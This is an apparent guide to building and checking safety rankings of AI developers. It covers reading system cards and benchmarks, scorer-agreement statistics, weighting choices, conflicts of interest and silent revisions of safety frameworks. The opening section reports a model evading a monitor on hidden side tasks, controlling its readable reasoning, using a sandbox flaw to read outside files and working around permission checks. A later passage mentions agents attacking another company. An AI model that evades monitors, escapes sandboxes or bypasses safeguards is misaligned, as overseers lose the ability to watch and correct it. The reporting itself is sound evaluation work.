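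In Anthropic's tests on LinuxArena, which measures whether a model can complete a hidden side task undetected by a monitoring model, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. It was also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking, the written reasoning that a monitor can read. Anthropic calls these results weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. They don't show that Mythos 5.1 behaves differently in tests, but if it did, its written reasoning might not reveal it.

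Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability. A model can still undermine a test in other ways. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Records of ordinary use are a helpful check on test results, since a model is less likely to treat everyday work as a test. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. A list-maker can record this figure beside the test scores, noting that Anthropic's staff may not use the model as customers do.

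### Harms that a benchmark misses

Average benchmark scores are a poor guide for a purchaser worried about biological weapons, as the virology column in the table of May 2026 results shows. Qwen3.6 leads on HELM Safety but answered 99.5% of the hazardous virology questions, and GLM 5.1 leads on AIR-Bench but answered 98.4%. Grok 4.3 answered 43.9%, although it scored lower than Qwen3.6 on both benchmarks and its developer has an F.

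Someone building an agent that reads outside emails needs another test, one that measures how vulnerable agents are to prompt injection and malicious use. On the same dashboard's measure of this, lower scores are better, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5 and GLM 5.1 scored 75.8.

Some harms are hard to put into a benchmark. The Future of Life Institute cites psychosis associated with AI use and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves, and advises treating benchmark performance as a minimum. GPT-5.5 got full marks on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests, but that score can't rule out harm to a vulnerable person who talks to the model every night for a month.

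Stanford HAI cautions that rankings from English tests may not hold in other languages. On HELM Arabic, which includes a test of region-specific safety, a regional model called LLM-X scored 0.86 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.81. A bank in Cairo should therefore look for results in Arabic.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for a purchaser considering Claude Fable 5.1. It uses Anthropic's system card, so most of the evidence comes from the developer. It lists the configuration for each finding. It shouldn't include Claude Opus 4.7's HELM Safety score, which is for a different model.

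| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.1, with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Source | Anthropic's system card, 1 September 2026 |
| Access route | General release; Mythos 5.1 and Claude Security need separate entries |
| Safeguards | Blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity; allows searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs; on most interfaces, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 |
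| Settings | Purchaser to add the API identifier, system prompt, thinking mode and tools |
| Biological and chemical risk | The underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon; Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that it can't replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Cyber risk | About the same as Opus 4.8 while the safeguards work; Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off wrote exploits in 98.0% of Firefox trials; Anthropic found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 |
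| Harmful requests | Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models; the system prompt on claude.ai helped, so API customers should test their own |
| Honesty | Mythos 5.1 more often went along with system prompts that told it to state low-harm falsehoods than recent Claude models did |
| Misalignment | Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", having raised it from "very low" in August 2026 |
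| Outside testing | METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research and concluded that it probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks |
| Still to check | Prompt injection with the purchaser's own tools, performance in the users' languages, and how often the safeguards block legitimate work |

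## Testing whether a list can be trusted

A list is reliable if another careful team would produce much the same list from the same evidence. It is valid if the developers near the top really are safer than those near the bottom. A list can be reliable without being valid. For example, anyone who ranked developers by the length of their safety frameworks would get the same order every time, but a long framework may contain few firm promises. Unreliability is a more basic problem, because if two teams reach very different orders, at least one of them must be wrong.

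### Agreement between scorers

The share of judgements on which two scorers agree is easy to calculate, but it can be high by luck. If nearly every developer fails a criterion, two scorers who write "no" almost every time will usually agree, even if neither has read the evidence closely. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

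An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative alpha means the scorers disagree more often than they would by chance.

If two scorers each answer ten yes-or-no questions about a developer and disagree on two, alpha depends on how they answered the other eight.

| | Even mix of answers | Mostly "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Both said yes | 4 | 0 |
| Both said no | 4 | 8 |
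| Disagreed | 2 | 2 |
| Share of agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The expected disagreement is the chance that two of the twenty answers, picked at random, would differ. With ten yeses and ten noes, it is 10 ÷ 19, or 0.53. With two yeses and eighteen noes, it is 0.19, so disagreeing on two questions out of ten, a rate of 0.20, is slightly worse than chance.

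*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses Krippendorff's bands, in which 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative and anything lower is unreliable. Both columns of the example fall in the lowest band, although the scorers agreed 80% of the time.

Scores on a scale need one more step, because a score of 75% is closer to 50% than to 0%. If the scores are evenly spaced, the usual method is to square the gap between two scores, so a gap of 75 points counts nine times as much as a gap of 25. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) assumes that marks from 1 to 5 are evenly spaced.

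Of the three main indices, only the Transparency Index publishes enough data for outsiders to estimate alpha. Its scorers agreed on 89.4% of their judgements, so the observed disagreement was 0.106. The average provisional score was about 31 out of 100, which suggests that roughly 31% of the answers were yes. Two random answers would then differ about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69), and alpha would be about 0.75, in the tentative band. Alpha can't have been above 0.79, because the expected disagreement on a yes-or-no question is never much more than 0.5. Wan and colleagues then settled every disagreement by discussion and let the companies reply, so the final scores are probably more reliable than this estimate.

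Nobody outside SaferAI can do the same calculation for its ratings, because the published scores don't show how far apart the researchers were at the start. Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal", and they published only the scores they settled on. They do publish their reasons, so a sceptical user could run a small test by picking 50 of the 780 scores at random, asking a colleague to read the frameworks and score the same criteria without seeing SaferAI's answers, and calculating alpha for the two sets of scores. Fifty scores would be enough to reveal serious disagreement, but not to measure alpha precisely.

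The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish an alpha for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. Alpha allows for missing values, so it would work even though some reviewers skipped some domains. Other researchers who score developers' documents already report such figures. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how 186 release-time reports covered matters such as bias, privacy and energy use, and reported alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 and exact agreement of 85.4%.

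Low agreement can reflect different views among scorers rather than carelessness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes safety testing of AI for mental health in which three experts rated the same material. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, their alpha was −0.20, and when one expert scored high, the others tended to score low. The experts held different views of what an AI system should do in that setting, and they disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. The average of their scores may not represent any expert's view.

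The AI Safety Index could produce the same kind of split. One of its criteria credits companies for published safety research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Reviewers who disagree about this could read the same list of Anthropic's papers and give the company different grades. The institute acknowledges that its panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent. Publishing the spread of grades in each domain would show readers where these differences affect the results.

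### Categories that rise and fall together

Scorers can also agree because they share a general impression of a company. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, found signs of this at a global bank that was choosing software for building AI agents. A panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms and scored each on nine qualities, such as memory, planning and support for open standards. Scores on eight of the nine qualities had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total score.

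There is no obvious reason why a product with a good memory should also support open standards. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel was partly scoring the quality of the presentation, an error called the halo effect, and that its nine scores measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs". They couldn't check whether the panellists agreed because the bank had not kept the individual scores. Anyone making a list should keep these scores, since nobody can reconstruct them later.

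Their test for a halo uses Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the parts of a score rise and fall together and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.98 for the bank's nine qualities. Readers can run the same test on the public indices. Converting the AI Safety Index's published letters into numbers gives about 0.97 for its six domains, and SaferAI's four dimension scores give about 0.83. Part of that difference is because Cronbach's alpha tends to rise with the number of parts, and the two indices also cover different companies.

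A figure of 0.97 means that the six domain grades contain much less than six grades' worth of separate information, so a company's low marks in four domains don't give a purchaser four independent warnings. The figure doesn't prove that the institute's reviewers had a halo problem, because a company that spends heavily on safety will probably do well in several domains at once, whoever grades it.

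Ali and colleagues suggest asking for separate evidence on each quality and scoring the qualities in separate sessions, or having different specialists score them. The institute already assigns reviewers to the domains they know best. It could also have each reviewer grade all nine companies in one domain before opening the evidence for the next.

### Changed weights

Meta leads Google DeepMind by 21% to 20% in SaferAI's assessment, which gives each of its four dimensions a quarter of the total. A user who cares most about safeguards might double the weight of risk treatment:

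Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) ÷ 5 = 21.8

The two companies' order reverses. A smaller change would also reverse it, because the companies tie when risk treatment makes up about 32% of the total instead of 25%. The evidence doesn't show that 25% is a better weight than 32%.

The next table repeats the exercise for all twelve companies, doubling each dimension in turn.

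| Developer | Published place | Places when one dimension counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 5 to 8 |
| Amazon | 7 | 6 to 7 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 to 9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10 to 11 |
| Naver | 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic for first place if either risk identification or risk analysis counts double. SaferAI rounds the dimension scores to whole percentages, so a few of the closest changes in rank could disappear with exact figures. But Anthropic and OpenAI always take the top two places, the six companies from Meta to NVIDIA stay between fourth and ninth, and Magic, Naver and Cohere stay at the bottom.

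Ali and colleagues found the same pattern at the bank. They recalculated the totals with extra weight on governance and then with extra weight on ease of use. Every platform stayed in its group both times, but the extra weight on ease of use moved Writer above Microsoft and UiPath above two competitors. The top and middle groups were 18.7 points apart, while the best and worst platforms in the top group were 7.5 points apart. A list-maker who finds gaps like these can publish the groups without ranking the entries within them.

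A fuller example for list-makers is an index that ranks countries instead of developers. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) scored 135 countries on how they govern AI. They then calculated 47 sets of rankings, varying how they scaled, weighted and combined the indicators. They used some of these sets to give each country a range of places beside its official one.

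| Country | Official place | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

The published ranges show that Norway's first place is secure and that South Africa's 77th place depends heavily on the method. They come from 13 of the more conventional calculations, with the highest and lowest results left out, so they understate how far a country could move. Even among the conventional methods, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

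The biggest changes came from replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. A very low score in one area then lowers the result much more. In the simplest form of this average, a single zero makes the result zero, so Adeleke and colleagues added 50 to every score before multiplying. Applying the simplest form to the AI Safety Index's published letter grades would leave only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a score above zero, because each of the other six companies has an F in at least one domain. A fund that thinks no strength can make up for a failure in one domain might want this, but it should know that most of the exclusions result from the choice of average.

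They also dropped one indicator at a time to see which had the most influence. Removing a country's share of low-carbon energy caused the largest shifts, though many readers wouldn't expect it to affect a ranking on AI. The same test on a list of developers would show whether a developer's place depends on a single document or benchmark.

If one country scores higher than another in every area, changing the weights can't reverse their order, as Adeleke and colleagues point out. Likewise, Google DeepMind has a better letter grade than Meta in all six domains of the AI Safety Index, so no set of domain weights could put Meta ahead.

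### Comparing one index with another

Five companies appear in all three main current indices: SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, the summer 2026 AI Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index. The table gives their order relative to one another in each index.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
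| Meta | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Here *d* is the difference between a company's two places and *n* is the number of companies:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × the sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Each company has a *d* of 1, so the sum of *d*² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and it is 0.7 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index.

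The correlation of 0.9 is based on only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and five of those orders would give a correlation of at least 0.9, so chance alone would produce a match this close about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the two indices measure something in common, but poor evidence of how well they would agree about other companies. A modest change in SaferAI's weights would lower Anthropic's score slightly and raise OpenAI's slightly, which would reduce the correlation to 0.8.

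The five are also an unusual group, because all of them have published a safety framework. The comparison leaves out fifteen developers that at least one of the three indices covers. IBM came first in the Transparency Index with 95 points, but neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has scored it. A purchaser considering IBM therefore knows that it discloses a great deal but can't use either of the other indices to check how good its safety practices are.

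When two indices disagree, it helps to find out why. Investors have faced this problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters and, like lists of AI developers, rely heavily on what companies disclose. The best-known study of why these ratings differ is *Aggregate Confusion* by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between agencies' ratings and traced the disagreement to three sources.

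| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would look like for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: raters judge the same subject differently | 56% | One rater judges outside testing by the developer's promise and another by the testers' report |
| Scope: raters cover different subjects | 38% | One rater includes military use of AI and another doesn't |
| Weight: raters give subjects different importance | 6% | One rater counts governance for a quarter of the total and another for a sixth |

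Weights explain little of the disagreement between ESG ratings. This could be quite different for AI developers, where there are far fewer ratings to study. Even so, a list-maker with limited time should probably spend more of it defining each criterion than adjusting weights. Weights matter most when developers' scores are close, as Meta's and Google DeepMind's are in SaferAI's table.

It can be hard to tell why two indices disagree, as with those two companies. Stelling and colleagues explain that their order differs from other indices because they score only safety frameworks. But this difference in scope can't explain much of the reversal, because the AI Safety Index has a separate domain for safety frameworks, with criteria taken from SaferAI, and Google DeepMind still scored higher there, with a C to Meta's C-. The reviewers may have read the same passages differently or given them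 different weights, and both companies had updated their frameworks since SaferAI's assessment. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without the reviewers' individual grades.

Disagreement between raters can be costly for an investor who relies on only one. In 2023, according to Cai and colleagues, one agency treated the governance of the Indian conglomerate Adani as a high risk, while another kept an A rating for its subsidiary Adani Green Energy. A critical report by the investment firm Hindenburg then cut the group's market value by about £100 billion. The fall doesn't prove that the A rating was wrong, since a share price can drop for reasons that a rating doesn't cover. But an investor who had seen both ratings would have known to ask why they differed.

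### Shared evidence and conflicts of interest

Agreement between two indices is a weaker sign that they are reliable if they use the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded safety frameworks partly on evidence from SaferAI, and for safety research the institute used AI Lab Watch's records and added newer papers. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage in Meta's framework, the institute's reviewers might have missed it too, and both indices would mark Meta down because of the same mistake. The 0.9 correlation between them is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if each had gathered its evidence independently.

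All the indices also depend on what developers publish, so three raters who believe the same misleading document will agree with each other and all be wrong.

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and ranks it third, which is the clearest conflict of interest in these indices. Removing G42 from the table wouldn't change the order of the other eleven companies or the median of 18%. But G42 had by far the best score for its management committee on risk, so removing it could lower the 54% for best practice, which Stelling and colleagues offer as proof that higher scores are achievable. On the committee criterion, SaferAI's example from industry is partly its own work. The practice may still be a good one for other companies to copy, but SaferAI could publish the best-practice figure with and without G42.

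SaferAI also has an intellectual stake in its criteria, because it wrote the risk-management scheme behind them. This is common among raters and isn't improper, but it means a high score shows that a framework closely matches SaferAI's idea of good risk management, which other experts might not share.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest, but they do have public positions. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the index's criteria is how companies engage with proposed AI safety laws. It would be hard to find seven AI safety experts who had never taken a position on regulation, and such a panel might know less. The institute prints each reviewer's affiliations in the report, so readers can take them into account.

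People can also move between raters and the companies they rate. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 Transparency Index, began a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page and say that the team had finalised all the scores before he started, that he took no part in the project afterwards, and that another researcher independently reviewed his contributions. Google's score fell by six points from the previous year, which gives no sign of favouritism, although the criteria had also changed. A list-maker could adopt a stricter rule that scorers stop working on a company as soon as they start discussing a job there.

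Large research groups have a similar problem because so many of their members work in the field. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues disclose that some of them had contributed to the models or evaluations they were studying, and say that they handled every document in the same way, whoever had worked on it. A further safeguard would be to have someone with no connection to a model score the documents about it.

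Before relying on a list, a fund or purchaser can ask who pays for the list, whether the list-maker sells advice to any company it rates, and which scorers have worked for those companies. If there is a connection, the simplest check is to remove the affected scores and see whether the list changes.

### Later events

The most direct test of validity is whether developers with higher grades go on to cause less harm. Testing the AI Safety Index this way requires incidents from after its cutoff of 3 June 2026, because its reviewers had already taken earlier ones into account. For instance, xAI's F for current harms partly reflects reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, so those reports can't serve as independent evidence that the grade is accurate.

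Those earlier incidents do show how misleading a simple count would be. The Future of Life Institute's summary of current harms mentions specific incidents or allegations of harm involving each of the four highest-rated companies, as well as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. It mentions none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral. Judging safety by this count would place two of the three companies with a failing overall grade among the safest.

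OpenAI ranks second in the index, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after the cutoff. This is a serious mark against OpenAI, but one event can't show whether the ranking works, because even a good ranking would have some accidents near the top.

Developers' incident records are hard to compare, partly because a company with hundreds of millions of users has many more chances to cause harm than one with few, and attracts more lawsuits and press attention. Some companies also disclose far more of their incidents than others. The table shows how these two problems can reverse a comparison between two hypothetical developers.

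| | Hazel | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Known incidents in a year | 20 | 2 |
| Users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Known incidents per million users | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of incidents that become known | 80% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 25 | 10 |
| Actual incidents per million users | 0.25 | 2 |

Hazel has ten times as many known incidents as Juniper. But Juniper has twice as many per user, and eight times as many per user after allowing for unreported incidents.

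A list-maker would struggle to fill in most of this table. Wan and colleagues found that how people use models after release is among the subjects companies disclose least about. A company that publishes its model's weights may not even know how many people run private copies. Nobody knows what share of incidents stays hidden, either. Even when the number of users is known, it is a crude measure of exposure, because an AI agent with access to a company's computer systems can do more damage than a thousand people asking for recipes.

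Chance adds to the problem because serious incidents are rare. Suppose two developers have equal exposure and every incident becomes known, but one averages two serious incidents a year and the other averages four. If the incidents happen independently, the safer developer will have at least as many as the other in about 27% of years. A single year of data could therefore easily give the wrong impression of whether a list is useful.

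Any such test is also less informative about the gravest risks, because those events are rare. Even if no model helps anyone carry out a biological attack in a given year, some developers may still have had inadequate safeguards.

A list-maker can still set up a fair test. It would fix the grades on a certain date, define a serious incident in advance, and count only later incidents that courts, victims or outside investigators have confirmed. It would group the incidents by severity and compare only developers with roughly similar products and numbers of users. After several years, the results might show whether the grades predict serious incidents.

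A list can be tested sooner against developers' conduct than against serious accidents, because developers release models far more often than they cause such accidents. A list-maker could record in January which developers it expects to publish a system card on the day of each release, name their outside testers and keep the promises in their safety frameworks, then check every release until December. If high-rated developers did these things no more often than low-rated ones, the list would have failed to predict conduct, which is much easier to predict than harm.

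## Keeping a list up to date

An accurate list can become wrong within a few months, because developers rewrite their frameworks, replace their models and have new incidents. Readers who see an old score without its date may think it is current.

### How quickly scores expire

Anthropic released five more versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy after SaferAI scored version 2.2, from 3.0 on 24 February 2026 to 3.4 on 8 July, about five weeks apart on average. For *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that SaferAI scored.

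| Developer | Version current in early December 2025 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | 1.1 (February 2025) | 2 (April 2026) |
| Microsoft | 1 (February 2025) | February 2026 |
| Naver | First version (June 2024) | 2.0 (July 2026) |
| xAI | August 2025 | December 2025, June 2026 |
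| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, NVIDIA, OpenAI | First or second version | None found |

Half of the scores in SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, updated in July 2026, are for documents that the developers have since replaced.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer 2026 index on 3 June, and it warns on the index's web page that the index may not reflect recent events. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 36 days later, on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). By 21 July, xAI had also released Grok 4.5 and Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1. The index's benchmark results were for older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

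The cut-off also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's sandbox incident in September.

Access to a model can change even faster. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that by 12 June the US government had barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and lifted the ban on 30 June. During those weeks, a foreign buyer could have found Mythos on a list of approved models even though Anthropic wasn't allowed to supply it.

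Every list needs a cut-off date so that the scorers judge all the candidates on evidence from the same period. The list-maker should print that date beside the scores so that readers don't assume the scores reflect later events.

### How Zhu looked for silent changes

The quickest way to find out what a new version changes is to read the developer's account of the revision, which could be a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). Zhu measured how much these accounts leave out. A silent change is a material change to a safety framework that the developer's account does not identify.

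Seven of the twelve developers have published more than one version, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs, covering 710 commitments. Five of the other pairs came with a redline, so Zhu treated them as having no silent changes.

A statement counts as a commitment if it commits the developer to a practice, even if the wording is "may" rather than "must". Zhu looked for each commitment from the older version in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it elsewhere, such as to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

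A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold, who has to act, how firmly the commitment binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording that leaves the commitment equally strong isn't material.

One change in Google DeepMind's framework shows how the coding works. Version 2.0, from February 2025, set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, requires the model to have "been used" in this way and compares progress only with "historical rates".

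| Step | Question | Answer for Google DeepMind's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Where is the matching passage in the new version? | In the definition of the same capability level |
| Materiality | Does the change alter one of the six features? | Yes, the threshold |
| Direction | Is the commitment stronger or weaker? | Weaker, because it has lost its figure |
| Account | Would a reader of the developer's account learn that this commitment had changed in this way? | Only partly, because the announcement reported that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels |

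If AI progress reached twice its 2020–2024 rate, a scorer using version 2.0 could cite that figure and ask Google DeepMind whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, the company could reply that "historical rates" include the faster years since 2024.

The coding is debatable, because under Zhu's rules anything after "e.g." is an illustration, and changing an illustration is immaterial unless it alters the rule it illustrates. But Google DeepMind also removed the baseline years and the words "can or", so Zhu seems right to call the new threshold weaker.

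### What the developers left out

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision. The other four were from xAI, which published no such accounts. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight pairs and counted the unannounced ones in two ways.

| How the account treated the change | Changes | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced it | 140 | Not silent | Not silent |
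| Partly announced it, by mentioning the commitment or its type but not how it changed | 134 | Silent | Not silent |
| Did not identify it | 118 | Silent | Silent |
| Share of changes that were silent | | 64% | 30% |

The change to Google DeepMind's threshold counts as silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one. The strict figure is the better measure of whether a changelog can replace reading the framework, and it shows that a changelog can't. On the lenient reading, the accounts contained at least a hint of 70% of the changes, so a changelog is still a good guide to where to look first.

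On the strict reading, the share of changes left out of the developer's account ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. Microsoft's changelog had six items for 21 material changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but left out 58 of the 86 changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, and length made little difference. Eight pairs are too few to establish either pattern.

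A redline avoids most of this problem. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlines, for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision omitted two of the five on the strict reading. But a redline doesn't show which edits are material, and Anthropic published none for version 3.0, its largest revision.

Developers had weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes Zhu examined across all twelve pairs. The 306 include xAI's changes but exclude new commitments, which have no earlier text to compare. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is still 70%.

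These figures do not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Developers also added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision, and the study doesn't measure how important each commitment is. For example, a promise not to release a dangerous model matters more than several promises about how often to hold a meeting.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but more likely to mention it without making clear what had changed. A list-maker who relies on changelogs could therefore score a framework too generously, whatever the developer's motive.

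### How far to trust these figures

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and decided the disputed cases. A Claude model helped with the first coding and repeated it three times. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the developers in the study, so an independent human check would be especially useful for comparing Anthropic with its competitors.

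The two later models' judgments of whether a change was material closely matched Zhu's, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. On whether the developer had announced, partly announced or failed to identify the change, the alphas were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.67 needed for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. On the same sample, the models' strict figures were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

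The lenient figure depends more on judgement than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the cases in which the repeated codings disagreed with the original, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

Both figures also depend on what counts as one change. If an account mentions a section but not the three commitments that changed in it, Zhu's main method can count three silent changes. Counting by section instead gives 49% on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. Zhu also had no other industry to compare with, so the study can't show whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing their revisions. The study supports reading the full text, but it isn't strong enough to rank developers by how often they make silent changes.

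### Weaker promises to pause

Promises to stop work on a dangerous model are among the most important in a framework. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Zhu quotes the old and new wording of several related commitments.

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the developer announce the change? |
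|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it can't meet its own safety procedures | "Act promptly" to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until the safeguards are ready | No |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Pause training of a sufficiently capable model until the required security is in place | Delay development as needed while it has a significant lead over competitors | Yes |
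| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk level | Release it only with strong evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate" or lower | Yes |

Two other developers now allow themselves to consider what competitors do. Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, and OpenAI mentions this in the changelog. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose.

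There are arguments for some of these changes. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable. If one company pauses while less careful competitors continue, the pause may do little for safety. Meta's earlier framework already called for reducing the risk to a moderate level, and the new one calls for evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, so the change is smaller than the changelog suggests.

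But if every developer makes its promises depend on what its competitors do, one careless company can give all the others a reason to weaken theirs. Reviewers for the institute described the changes as a "moving goalpost". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse its change and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Axios notes that these voluntary pledges are weakening before governments have established a lasting alternative.

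Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker standard. A scorer can give a developer credit under a criterion about openness for explaining a change, but should still lower its score for the commitment if the new promise is weaker.

### Comparing one edition with the next

A developer's score can fall from one edition to the next because the list-maker changed the criteria, the companies it assessed or the way it collected evidence. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer got worse.

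The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the two years are not directly comparable. More than half the criteria in 2025 were new, and not every company still prepared its own report. Wan and colleagues also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Without those three companies, the 2025 average is about 46, so they account for roughly five points of the drop.

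Individual companies' scores are a better guide, though the new criteria still affect them. Amazon lost two points and OpenAI lost 14. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

The clearest evidence of a change in openness comes from comparing disclosures on the same question in both years. For example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training, which was a loss of openness whatever happened to the rest of the index.

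The AI Safety Index has grown with each edition. It covered six companies in its first edition and seven in summer 2025, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Cumming lists eight for winter 2025, when Alibaba Cloud was added, and Mistral became the ninth in summer 2026. Mistral ranked last, so adding it didn't change any other company's rank. A newcomer with a high score would have moved the companies below it down the ranking, even if their scores had stayed the same.

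Changes in letter grades can also mislead, because they don't show how much a score changed. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. Their summer scores were 2.28 and 0.47. If the Future of Life Institute used the same grade boundaries and rounded down both times, OpenAI may have lost as little as 0.02 points, while DeepSeek lost at least 0.53.

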